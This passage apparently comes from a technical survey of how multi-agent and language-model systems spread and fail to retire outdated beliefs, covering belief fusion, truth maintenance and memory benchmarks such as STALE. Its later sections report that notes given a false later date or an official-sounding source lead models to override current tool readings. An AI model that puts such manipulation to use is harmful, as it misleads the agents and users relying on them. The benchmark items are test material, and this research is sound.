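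In their model, each agent represents what it knows as a Bayesian network, which is a set of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on the others. An agent publishes its probabilities for the quantities it knows best, and its subscribers replace their own figures with the published ones. Their main example has a sensor that reports $S$ to two observers. The observers draw conclusions $L_1$ and $L_2$ and send them to a supervisor. The correct joint probability of the two conclusions is

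$$P(L_1, L_2) = \sum_S P(L_1 \mid S)\, P(L_2 \mid S)\, P(S),$$

which includes the sensor's belief $P(S)$ once. When each observer sends only its own conclusion, $P(S)$ enters the supervisor's calculation twice. Suppose the sensor gives a cut a probability of 0.8 and both observers pass this on unchanged. The correct weights for "cut" and "no cut" are 0.8 and 0.2. With the double counting they become 0.64 and 0.04, which is 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

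The repair begins with an algorithm that searches the map of who sends messages to whom for any quantity that can reach the same agent by separate routes. Agents on those routes then send the shared quantity along with their conclusions, so the supervisor receives $P(L_1, S)$ and $P(L_2, S)$. The supervisor divides one of these messages by $P(S)$ before multiplying them, so the result counts the sensor's belief only once. In the earlier example, the planning agent would divide 64 by 4 twice and return to odds of 4 to 1.

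Finding the routes requires a complete map of the communication links, but after that the agents need only local information. The links also can't form a loop, because the model doesn't allow an agent to influence those it learns from. Language-model agents that discuss a problem back and forth violate this assumption.

The division can fail even without loops. Suppose two agents each publish one quantity to the same two analysts, who both report to a manager. The analysts agree on the probability of each quantity but may disagree on the joint probability of the two, so the manager has no single shared belief to divide out. Langevin and Valtorta suggest making one agent responsible for the joint probability, or adding a proxy agent that reconciles the two versions, for example by averaging them.

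### Merging estimates whose origin is unknown

Often nobody has a map of the links. In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced *covariance intersection*, a way to merge numerical estimates safely without knowing what they share. Engineers use it in tracking and robotics. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains it by comparing it with "naïve fusion", which treats errors in the estimates as unrelated.

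Each estimate $\hat x$ comes with a variance $P$, the expected squared error. Naïve fusion adds up the precision of the estimates, where precision is $1/P$:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P_1} + \frac{1}{P_2}.$$

Suppose two agents estimate the mapping service's response time as 200 milliseconds with a variance of 100, but one copied its estimate from the other. Naïve fusion, which treats the estimates as independent, gives a variance of 50. With ten identical estimates copied from the same source, it gives 10, though the expected squared error is still 100.

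Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of a sum:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad \hat x = P\left(\frac{\omega\,\hat x_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,\hat x_2}{P_2}\right),$$

with $\omega$ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. For the copied response time, every value of $\omega$ gives a variance of 100. The method is *conservative*, meaning that the stated uncertainty is never smaller than the real one, whatever the estimates have in common. This guarantee holds only if the original estimates were conservative too. An agent that misread a page and reported a tiny variance would still mislead the group.

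Covariance intersection never improves on the better estimate of a single number. With variances of 1 and 4, the best choice is $\omega = 1$, which keeps the first estimate and ignores the second. The method helps when agents estimate several quantities and are more accurate on different ones. Suppose one agent's variances for the response times of two servers are 1 and 9, another agent's are 9 and 1, and each agent's errors for the two servers are unrelated. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 for both servers. Naïve fusion would give 0.9, which is correct only if one agent's errors are unrelated to the other's.

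This safe method therefore discards real evidence when the estimates happen to be independent. If the planning agent gives each of the three relayed reports a weight of one third, the combined likelihood ratio is $4^{1/3} \times 4^{1/3} \times 4^{1/3} = 4$, or 80 percent. That is right for one observation heard three times, but three independent observations would justify 98 percent. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, proved that no method gives a tighter guaranteed bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their shared errors. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist.

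### How a connected group comes to agree

Agents' notes are mostly flat statements such as "the limit is 100" and rarely include a variance or a likelihood ratio. An agent that receives a conflicting statement has to decide what to give up, a problem logicians study as belief revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces much of the field to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose model covers a single change of belief.

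*BeliefFlow* (Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of model to networks. Each agent has current beliefs and ranks the other possibilities by plausibility, which determines what it would believe if it turned out to be wrong. At each step a random link becomes active, and the agent at one end sends its current beliefs to the agent at the other. If the message is compatible with the receiver's beliefs, the receiver adds it to them. Otherwise the receiver moves towards the message. Some agents change their minds at once, while others need to hear the message several times.

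Their theorem guarantees that all agents reach the same beliefs after finitely many messages, and then stop changing, under these conditions:

- Messages can travel, directly or through others, from every agent to every other agent.
- No agent starts with beliefs that contradict each other.
- Each agent has a fixed number of repetitions after which it accepts any message.
- The chance that a given link is the next to be active never falls below some positive minimum.

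The proof relies on the random order of messages. Any link can always come next, so every finite sequence of messages eventually occurs. In some of these sequences, one agent repeats its beliefs until a second accepts them, the second does the same to a third, and so on until the whole group holds them. Once everyone agrees, further messages change nothing. The proof does not depend on whether the beliefs are true.

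In simulations with 20 agents, half the runs on well-connected networks reached agreement within 500 messages, or about 25 received per agent. Some sparse networks needed many thousands of messages.

In the group from the entropy table, seven agents hold the old limit of 100 and three hold the new limit of 60. Suppose each agent adopts whatever it hears, and every pair is equally likely to talk next, in either direction. A message from an agent holding 100 to one holding 60 is always as likely as the reverse, so the expected number of agents holding 60 stays at three. The group eventually agrees, so either all ten agents or none end up holding 60. The chance that all ten do is therefore 30 percent, and the other 70 percent of the time everyone agrees on the outdated limit. The entropy falls from 0.88 bits to zero in both cases.

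If all ten agents start with 100, discussion can't help. Schwind and colleagues proved that agents keep any belief they all share at the start, however messages pass between them.

One agent that never listens can also determine what a whole connected group believes. If its beliefs are consistent, it needs to send messages to only one member for everyone to eventually accept them. An agent that rereads either an old configuration file or the provider's current documentation before every message would have this effect. If a third agent hears from two such agents, one using each source, it never stops switching between 100 and 60.

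*Characterizing Consensuses in Belief Flow Networks*, a follow-up by Schwind, Bourgne and Inoue (2026), examines which belief a group will settle on. If the agents' starting beliefs are all compatible, the only possible outcome is all of those beliefs combined. If they conflict, the result can depend on who speaks first.

In one example, Alice, an engineer, believes that a prototype meets its safety and performance standards. Charles, an auditor, believes that it meets neither. Bob, the project manager, has no view on this but believes the client will continue the project. Alice and Charles each talk only to Bob. All three can end up with Alice's view if Bob exchanges messages with her first, or with Charles's view if Bob starts with Charles, even though no one has inspected the prototype again.

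Bob's belief about the client survives both times because nobody disputes it. But it can disappear if Alice and Charles can talk directly. Charles might think that if the prototype were good enough, the client would leave and build it elsewhere. When Alice convinces him that it is good enough, he concludes that the client will leave, and he can then pass this belief to the others. The group ends up agreeing on something that none of them believed at the start.

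In general, when the starting beliefs conflict, a statement can become the consensus only if it meets two conditions. Each agent's starting beliefs must either follow from the statement or contradict it. At least one agent's beliefs must also conflict with the combined beliefs of the statement's supporters who can reach that agent, directly or through other supporters. If both conditions hold, some choice of rankings, revision rules and message order makes the statement the consensus, but the conditions don't give the probability of that outcome. Schwind cautions in AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents?* (2026) that using the result requires knowing the whole network and that it doesn't directly predict what real groups will do.

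### When agents revising in parallel reach the truth

A group can do much better when its members share what their observations rule out. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* (Gierasimczuk and Skafte, 2026) models agents that each receive a separate stream of observations, revise their beliefs at the same time, and combine the results at every stage.

Suppose the limit could be 40, 60 or 100 requests a minute. The routing agent sees the service refuse a steady 90, which rules out 100. The reporting agent sees it accept a steady 50, which rules out 40. Each agent has two possibilities left, but they share only 60. In the paper's terms, each agent uses *conditioning*, which deletes every possibility that an observation excludes. The merge then keeps only the possibilities that no agent has deleted.

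Gierasimczuk and Skafte proved that a group using this method can identify the truth whenever a single agent that saw all the observations could do so by conditioning. Repetition is harmless because deleting 100 three times has the same effect as deleting it once. The rumour problem arises when agents add up degrees of support, which conditioning doesn't use.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that BeliefFlow doesn't make:

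| | BeliefFlow | Parallel conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| What agents receive | Other agents' current beliefs | Observations of the world |
| Must these be true? | No | Yes, always |
| Must the group see all the relevant evidence? | No | Yes, though no single agent has to |
| Starting point | Beliefs and rankings can differ | Everyone has the same suitable ranking |
| How beliefs combine | One message at a time | A merge of all agents' remaining possibilities |
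| Where the group ends up | One shared belief, true or false | The true state |

Agents that receive only true observations can still reach a false agreement if their beliefs are merged badly. Gierasimczuk and Skafte also consider agents that rerank the possibilities without deleting any. In one example, three agents start out favouring a false possibility. One receives the observation that would correct this, while the other two see only things that fit both the true and false possibilities. A majority vote over their rankings keeps the false one on top forever. Keeping only the comparisons that all agents share is only slightly better, because it leaves the two possibilities tied.

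They propose a merge that gives priority to whatever an agent has changed since the start, so that one well-informed agent can outweigh two that have learned nothing. It works in their examples with true observations, but they only conjecture that it works in general. It can fail when agents make errors. If one agent receives a false observation and another receives the correction, the merge may keep the false observation because it ignores which came later. Ranking the agents by reliability fixes this example, but reversing the ranking brings the wrong answer back.

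The assumption that observations are always true fails when the world changes. Suppose the routing agent sees the service accept 90 requests a minute on Monday and correctly deletes 40 and 60 from its list of possible limits. If the provider then cuts the limit to 60, the true value is no longer on the list, and no later observation can restore it. When the service refuses 90 requests a minute on Wednesday, the agent deletes 100 and has nothing left. The empty list shows that something is wrong, but recovery requires identifying which deletions relied on Monday's observation.

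### Storing the reasons for each belief

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each belief with its *justifications*, the other beliefs that support it. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications currently holds, and "out" otherwise. A separate reasoning program supplies the beliefs and justifications, and the truth maintenance system determines which beliefs still have support.

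Here is how it would handle a chain of three beliefs that starts with the old limit:

| Belief | Stored reason | Before the correction | After an agent withdraws A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The limit is 100 a minute | Monday's reading of the documentation | In | Out |
| B. Importing 6,000 records takes an hour | A, and the number of records | In | Out |
| C. An import started at 5:00 will be ready for the 6:30 report | B | In | Out |

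A text search for the old limit would miss B and C, but the truth maintenance system finds them by following the stored reasons. The system keeps the number of records because it never depended on the limit. The reasoning program can then use that number and the new limit to work out that the import takes 100 minutes and has to start by 4:50.

A belief stays in if it has another valid justification. If someone has also moved the report to 8:00 and the system has stored this as a second justification for C, C stays in when B goes out. A justification can also require that another belief be *out*. For example, an agent can store "the limit is 100, unless there is a notice of a change." When a notice arrives, the default goes out, along with everything that depends on it.

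Doyle's system doesn't let beliefs support each other in a circle. If the only reason for B is D and the only reason for D is B, the system accepts neither. Agents can easily create such a circle by citing each other's notes.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) replaces a belief's single in-or-out status with a label listing the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The label for B would contain "limit 100" and "6,000 records". The system can keep conclusions based on a limit of 100 alongside those based on 60, because it records that the two limits can't both hold. An agent can then switch from one limit to the other without repeating its reasoning. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every new assumption, although the system stores only the smallest sets it needs. Labels like these would also expose a rumour by showing that three reports all rest on one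 source, "Monday's burst of refusals".

In the distributed form, each agent maintains its own beliefs and coordinates with the others on shared ones. David Bridgeland and Michael Huhns (1990) required every agent to be internally consistent and to agree with the others on the status of shared beliefs, while private beliefs could differ. An agent may hold a belief just because another agent sent it, but at least one agent must have its own reason for it. Suppose the routing agent holds A, the planning agent derives B from A, and the reporting agent derives C from B. If the routing agent withdraws A, the planning agent has to be notified and withdraw B, and the reporting agent then withdraws C. Cindy Mason and Rowland Johnson's 1989 distributed version of de Kleer's approach lets agents keep disagreeing while they exchange results and the assumptions behind them.

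All of these systems depend on someone recording the reasons for a belief when it is formed. So does PACMI, a recent system that applies dependency tracking to agents' memory. If the planning agent stores B without its reason, withdrawing A leaves B and C in place. The chain also has to start outside the system. If the provider lowers the limit and no agent checks, A keeps its original justification and the system keeps all three beliefs.

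## Tests of whether an agent notices that a stored fact has expired

Most language-model agents store notes without the reasons behind them, so a program can't trace which notes a new fact has made false, and the model has to notice for itself. Researchers test this by giving the model an old fact and a later change, then asking a question whose answer depends on the change.

### Conflicts that no message states

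*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios about changes in a user's life, with three questions for each. Every scenario contains an implicit conflict between an old statement and a new one. In half the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who says they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the conflict is *propagated*, meaning that a change in a different attribute makes the old statement false.

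In their example of a propagated conflict, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and asks what gear to buy. Months later the user mentions a leg broken at basketball and asks how to recover. Neither of them brings up the commute again. The benchmark then asks three questions in separate runs:

- *State resolution*: does the user still commute by bike? The model should recognise that this has changed.
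- *Premise resistance*: since the user rides every day, can the model write a bike maintenance plan? It should reject the premise.
- *Implicit policy adaptation*: can the model suggest a commute plan for this week? The plan should take the injury into account, although the question doesn't mention it.

Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The old and new statements each appear in a longer conversation, and sessions on unrelated subjects extend the history to as many as 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8 percent of the time.

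The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Where there are two figures, the first is for same-attribute conflicts and the second for propagated ones.

| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
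| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, a memory system using GPT-4o mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem, the prototype described below, using GPT-4o mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models without added memory, at 55.2 percent. When asked directly, it recognised 92 percent of same-attribute changes, but it complied with most requests that assumed the old fact was still true. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76 percent of these changes but adapted its plans to only 39 percent. A model can therefore detect that a fact has expired when asked about it and still use the fact when answering a different question.

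The new fact was often available when a system failed. LightMem was the best of the five existing memory systems in the test. On the planning questions, it retrieved the new evidence 67.8 percent of the time, but 78.6 percent of its answers in those cases were still wrong. On questions with a false premise, 99 percent of its answers were wrong even when it had retrieved the new evidence. The problem began when LightMem stored the new fact. It looked up three old notes for comparison, and the matching note was among them in 60.5 percent of cases. LightMem classified only 3.3 percent of these matching notes as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store.

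Chao and colleagues also examined attention in two Qwen models, meaning the weights that set how much one part of a text influences the processing of another. Attention to the old session was low while the models read the new one, so they probably didn't reconcile the two before the question. On the planning questions, correct answers were associated with relatively more attention to the new session. This is only a correlation, from at most 20 examples per group.

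Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user accustomed to the pace of life in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. Chao and colleagues take this to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could also be on holiday in the desert. A low score on an item like this may reflect reasonable caution.

### CUPMem and the scores of newer models

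CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, tries to settle conflicts when new information arrives. It sorts notes about the user into fixed categories. When a session brings a change, CUPMem looks for related notes in the categories the change directly concerns, in others it might affect, and in the rest of the store. A language model then decides whether to keep each old note, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. After the broken leg, the search should reach the cycling note even though it belongs to a different category. When answering, CUPMem treats only active notes as current and blocks requests that assume a stale note is still true.

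With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false premises. But CUPMem acted on only 32 percent of same-attribute changes and 43 percent of propagated ones, well below the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it read the whole history. CUPMem also depends on a list of categories that its designers fixed in advance, so a change that fits none of them could go unnoticed.

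Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found that outdated plans are hard to catch because they can rely on an old fact without stating it. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers for outdated assumptions, it caught 88 percent of them when the question asked about the old fact directly and all of them when the question took the old fact for granted, but only 38 percent in open-ended plans. For example, a list of weekend activities in Seattle doesn't have to say that the user lives there, so a checker that looks only at what the answer states will miss the outdated assumption.

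Newer models have scored higher on STALE. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) ran all 400 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna. Sun and He used Claude Sonnet 5, first with short extracts from the history and then with a procedure that checks each answer against known changes and rewrites it if needed. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the propagated conflicts to an agent that rejoins a team after an absence, and tested a filter for the agent's old notes. The studies used different prompts, judges and questions, so their scores don't form a single ranking.

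| Test | Model | Information or method | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Whole history in context | 69.8 |
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | HippoRAG 2, the best-scoring separate memory system | 56.5 |
| Sun and He | Claude Sonnet 5 | Short extracts | 39.5 |
| Sun and He | Claude Sonnet 5 | Short extracts, with answers checked and rewritten | 73.6 |
| Xiong and colleagues, propagated conflicts only | Gemini 3 Flash | Best comparison method / their filter | 70.3 / 88.8 |
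| Xiong and colleagues, propagated conflicts only | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Best comparison method / their filter | 26.9 / 54.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 67.5 percent of the false premises, close to its rates for recognising changes (71.5 percent) and acting on them (70.5 percent). Models can therefore avoid the extreme weakness that earlier ones showed on these questions, although some of the improvement could come from the different prompts and judge. Reading the whole history used about 238,000 tokens per question, compared with fewer than 7,000 for the memory systems.

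A memory system's score also depends heavily on the rest of the set-up. Mem0 scored 8.3 percent in the original test with GPT-4o mini and 48.3 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. CUPMem scored 51.7 percent in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) and 80.6 percent on 60 propagated scenarios in the test by Xiong and colleagues. It used about two million tokens per scenario in the latter test.

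### When an agent has to maintain its own notes

An agent that has worked for months can't always reread everything, so it has to decide what to write down, overwrite and drop. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used 78 questions from LongMemEval, a collection of long chat histories, to measure how much this harms a model's answers. Each question asks for the current value of a fact that changed between sessions. In the *full context* condition, the model read all the relevant sessions and then answered. In the *bounded memory* condition, it read one session at a time, rewrote a note of up to 300 characters after each, and answered from the note alone.

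| Model | Full context (%) | Bounded memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 77 |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly with the full context but incorrectly from its notes, and only one correctly from its notes but incorrectly with the full context. Patel attributes the failures to poor note maintenance rather than poor comprehension, because the same model usually interpreted the updates correctly when it had the full context. The wrong answers fit this explanation. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, and its note no longer contained the fact.

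But some of the drop from 92 to 77 percent may come from losing facts when a conversation is shortened to 300 characters, rather than from keeping outdated versions of them. Shortening could also lose facts that never changed, but all 78 questions are about facts that did, so the test has no comparison between the two.

Patel tested whether giving the note more space would help, using GPT-4.1 mini and 25 of the questions. When the history grew from about two sessions to 48 and the note stayed at 300 characters, accuracy fell from 68 to 28 percent. Allowing about 7,150 characters fixed four answers but spoiled four others, so accuracy stayed at 28 percent. A sample of 25 could easily miss a moderate benefit, but the result suggests that extra space is not enough if the agent uses it badly. The added sessions were about other subjects, so the test doesn't show what happens when the same fact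 changes many times.

Patel trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, by rewarding it for giving the current value in artificial conversations. On the real conversations, its number of correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78. This small gain came from a single training run.

### When the old and new versions are both in view

When an agent keeps every version of a fact, its search may return the wrong one. *StaleBench* (2026) found that similarity search returned the outdated version of real facts 53 percent of the time.

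Retrieving the right version of a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a list of 455 numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower one on the same subject. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer in the test is Kyd.

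The first experiment varied how much text the search returned to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answered 45 of 100 questions correctly when given about four statements (64 tokens), but only 32 when given about 34 statements (512 tokens). The retrieved text always included the newest statement, so the search had not missed the update. Accuracy was lowest on the 74 questions that also had an obsolete statement, falling from 25.7 to 12.2 percent. The shorter text already contained the obsolete statement, and adding mostly unrelated statements made it harder for the model to pick the newest one.

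A second experiment kept the amount of text the same. For each of the 74 questions, each model saw the newest statement and three unrelated ones, then the same set with the obsolete statement in place of one unrelated statement. The instructions said that higher-numbered statements were newer. Without the obsolete statement, both models answered every question correctly. With it, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the obsolete value.

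This isolates the effect of the competing statement but doesn't explain it. Many of the obsolete statements agree with what the models learned in training, for example that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the new ones contradict it. The models may therefore have chosen the obsolete answer because it was familiar, not because it came from the older note. An agent has no familiar answer for a little-known fact like one service's request limit, so the effect could be smaller for such facts. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names or the order reversed. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark that supplied the statements, warns that whether a low score shows a missing ability depends on the questions and the scoring rule.

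*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on facts that training couldn't supply, such as a refund a user had agreed with the company. The tasks came from customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest ones, a user gave a value in one session and revised it in another, and the agent then needed the latest value to call a tool correctly. Agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions.

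With similarity search over past sessions and GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the retrieved text contained the correct value in 55 of the hardest tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be somewhat higher than 30, because an automatic check looked for the value in the agent's tool calls and missed some that the agent had reformatted. A person who reviewed 100 cases disagreed with the check on seven, and in all seven the check had missed a use of the value.

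The search often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. Agents with this kind of memory completed 70, 35 and 45 percent of the hardest tasks in the three fields. Agents that instead rewrote a summary after every session completed 100, 70 and 100 percent. Patel's agents also rewrote their notes after every session and often lost the fact, so rewriting doesn't reliably keep a fact current. The histories in Mishra and Mishra's test were only about five sessions long, which probably made the task easier. (*TEPA (2026)* compares rules for updating memory directly.)

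A test that scores only the final answer can miss outdated values in the prompt, because a model given both an old and a current value may pick the current one on that test and the old one next time. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, therefore examined the text that a memory system passes to the model before it answers. Without a mechanism to retire old values, 70.3 percent of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, usually beside the current one.

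### Agents with outdated maps

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested agents in FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal. Stepping into a hole ends the game, which they count as a death. The agent starts with 64 notes, one for each square, recording whether it is safe. Some squares then change from ice to hole or the reverse. The agent sees the whole current grid, as either text or an image, along with its old notes.

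The first task was to identify the outdated notes. Sun and Zhang scored this with F1, which combines the share of outdated notes that the model found with the share of flagged notes that were outdated. A perfect score is 1. Four of the six models averaged above 0.88 when the grid was text. With images of the same grids, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, while GPT-4o's score fell by about 0.6 and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067.

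GLM-5.1 seems to have mostly repeated its notes. It flagged notes that called a square safe 5.0 percent of the time when the square was still safe and 4.5 percent when it was now a hole. Its explanations were fluent and expressed no doubt, but they often described squares that were not in the image. Qwen3.6-Plus's results had already shown that the images were readable.

The second task was to play. The main results are for grids shown as text, with clusters of changed squares:

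| Model | Deaths with outdated notes (%) | Deaths with no notes (%) | Deaths after filtering the notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 28.0 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

All four models died more often with outdated notes than with none, even though they were shown the current grid. GPT-4o's fatal games averaged 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for its successful ones, because it tended to walk straight into holes that were listed as safe in its notes.

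In the filtering step, the model compared its notes with the current grid and removed any it judged outdated. This prevented most of the extra deaths for GPT-4o, and replacing its judgments with perfect ones did not detectably improve the results further. Some deaths still occurred even when the false note had been removed and the grid showed the hole. In a small trial with images, filtering did not consistently help.

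The agent in this game sees every square, so its notes can hardly help and can do harm. In ordinary work, an agent keeps notes about things it can't currently see. The results show that an outdated note can override a direct observation, but not that agents are generally better off without memory.

### Limits of short, constructed scenarios

Every STALE scenario contains one change, chosen to make the old fact false. The scores therefore measure how agents perform after such a change, but not how often one occurs in months of ordinary use. They also don't cover facts that drift gradually or change several times. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) examines which features of an old note make an agent trust it, which the STALE scores don't measure.

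A test of only expired facts also can't reveal whether an agent wrongly discards facts that are still correct, such as a request limit that hasn't changed. Sun and He tried an earlier version of their checking procedure on a mix of changed and unchanged facts. It caught 97.5 percent of the real changes, but it also treated between 5 and 58 percent of the unchanged facts as outdated, depending on the type of case.

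In STALE, the conversation always contains evidence of the change, but an agent that uses outside services may never receive any. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) tests this situation with tasks in simulated apps. In the paper's introductory example, an agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and saves it. The number later passes to someone else without any notice, and the agent sends the next payment to a stranger.

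Each task ran for six sessions, and in one version the researchers changed the underlying data after the third session without telling the agents. Agents that relied on retrieved notes succeeded 83.4 percent of the time before the change and 18.4 percent afterwards. Agents that started from scratch each time succeeded in 68.9 percent of the later sessions. The agents with notes also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, while those without notes took one. The only evidence of the change was in the apps, so the agents had to check them again to find it and could not have avoided these errors by reasoning better about the conversation.

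## Experiments on why outdated information is trusted and hard to detect

An agent that rechecks a source must still choose the current value over its old note. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran tested this choice with four open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each task offered three actions, and a program scored the one the model chose.

### Old notes with and without a current value

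The 300 scenarios form two suites of 150. In the *Benefit* suite, the agent can't do the task without a stored fact. For example, a user asks it to book "my usual airline", and only the notes name the airline. In the *Safety* suite, the prompt also includes the current value, presented as a reading from an authoritative tool. For example, a calendar might list a meeting in Room B while an old note lists it in Room A.

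*Stale-value reliance* is how often the model acts on the outdated value. *Net harm* occurs when a note leaves the model less accurate than it would be with no memory at all. If $\hat a$ is the model's action and $a_{\text{stale}}$ is the action that follows the outdated value, then

$$\text{reliance} = P(\hat a = a_{\text{stale}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{mem}} = \text{accuracy with the note} - \text{accuracy with no memory},$$

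and a negative $\Delta_{\text{mem}}$ means net harm.

The same reliance on stale notes can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how accurate the model is without them. In the Benefit suite, the largest model followed the stale note every time. Without a note it had to guess and was right 37 percent of the time, so the stale note lowered its accuracy by 37 percentage points. In the Safety suite, it was always right without a note, and a stale note misled it every time, lowering its accuracy by 100 points.

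| Model size (billions of parameters) | Reliance with only the stale note (%) | Reliance with the current value shown and a plain stale note (%) | Reliance with the current value shown and the most convincing stale note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92 | 19 | 63 |
| 1.7 | 99 | 0 | 72 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 93 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Hu and Ramachandran call the behaviour in the first column over-trust, but that term is too strong. Nothing in those prompts suggested that the airline had changed, and the note was the only evidence, so a careful person would have followed it too.

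The other two columns show a weakness. The three larger models ignored a plain stale note when the current value was in view. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note more convincing in steps, for example by giving it a later date than the tool's reading. At the last step, the largest model followed the note in every scenario.

### What makes an old note convincing

To separate the causes, Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the stale note in the Safety suite. The note either had a heading that identified it as a note or had no heading. Its date was earlier or later than the current value's, its source was plain or official-sounding, and it came last or first in the prompt. Two settings for each feature give $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$ versions of every scenario. The effect of a feature is the average reliance in the eight versions that have it minus the average in the eight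 that don't.

| Change to the stale note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Later date than the current value | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

(Effects on reliance, in percentage points.)

Giving a statement a later date raised reliance on it by 56 points in the largest model and by 26 in the smallest. A date one day later was enough, and a bigger gap added little. In a separate test, the larger models were better at reading the dates, which probably made them easier to mislead. A later date is usually a good reason to prefer a statement, but here the dates were false. Agents can produce such dates by accident when they summarise old notes.

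Each figure in the table is an average over the other three features, which can hide interactions between features. For instance, a later date caused no jump when the heading was present, so restoring the heading is an easy protection. The reversal in the last row may be specific to Qwen3, because it didn't appear in the Llama models that Hu and Ramachandran also tested.

### Two remedies and their limits

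Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of presenting the same conflict. The first showed the old and current values together with no markings. The second added *metadata* giving each value's source and time. The third, called *pre-resolution*, removed the old value before the model saw the prompt.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Unmarked: accuracy (%) | With metadata (%) | After pre-resolution (%) |
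|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7 | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4 | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

Metadata helped every model but brought only the two larger ones to 90 percent. Pre-resolution worked for all four because it left almost no conflict for them to resolve, but in a real system something outside the model would first have to identify the stale value. Metadata must also be accurate, since the earlier experiment shows that a wrong date can mislead a model. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it increased reliance on the stale value.

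All four models are small, and the tests used fixed text. The "tool" was a dated line in the prompt, so the model couldn't call it again to check. The results therefore cover only how these models choose between statements in a prompt, not how an agent writes, updates and retrieves its notes. The effect also extends beyond memory. The smallest model followed the same wrong text 62 percent of the time when Hu and Ramachandran called it a document, compared with 31 percent when they called it a memory. The largest model showed no clear difference.

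### Outdated documents and larger models

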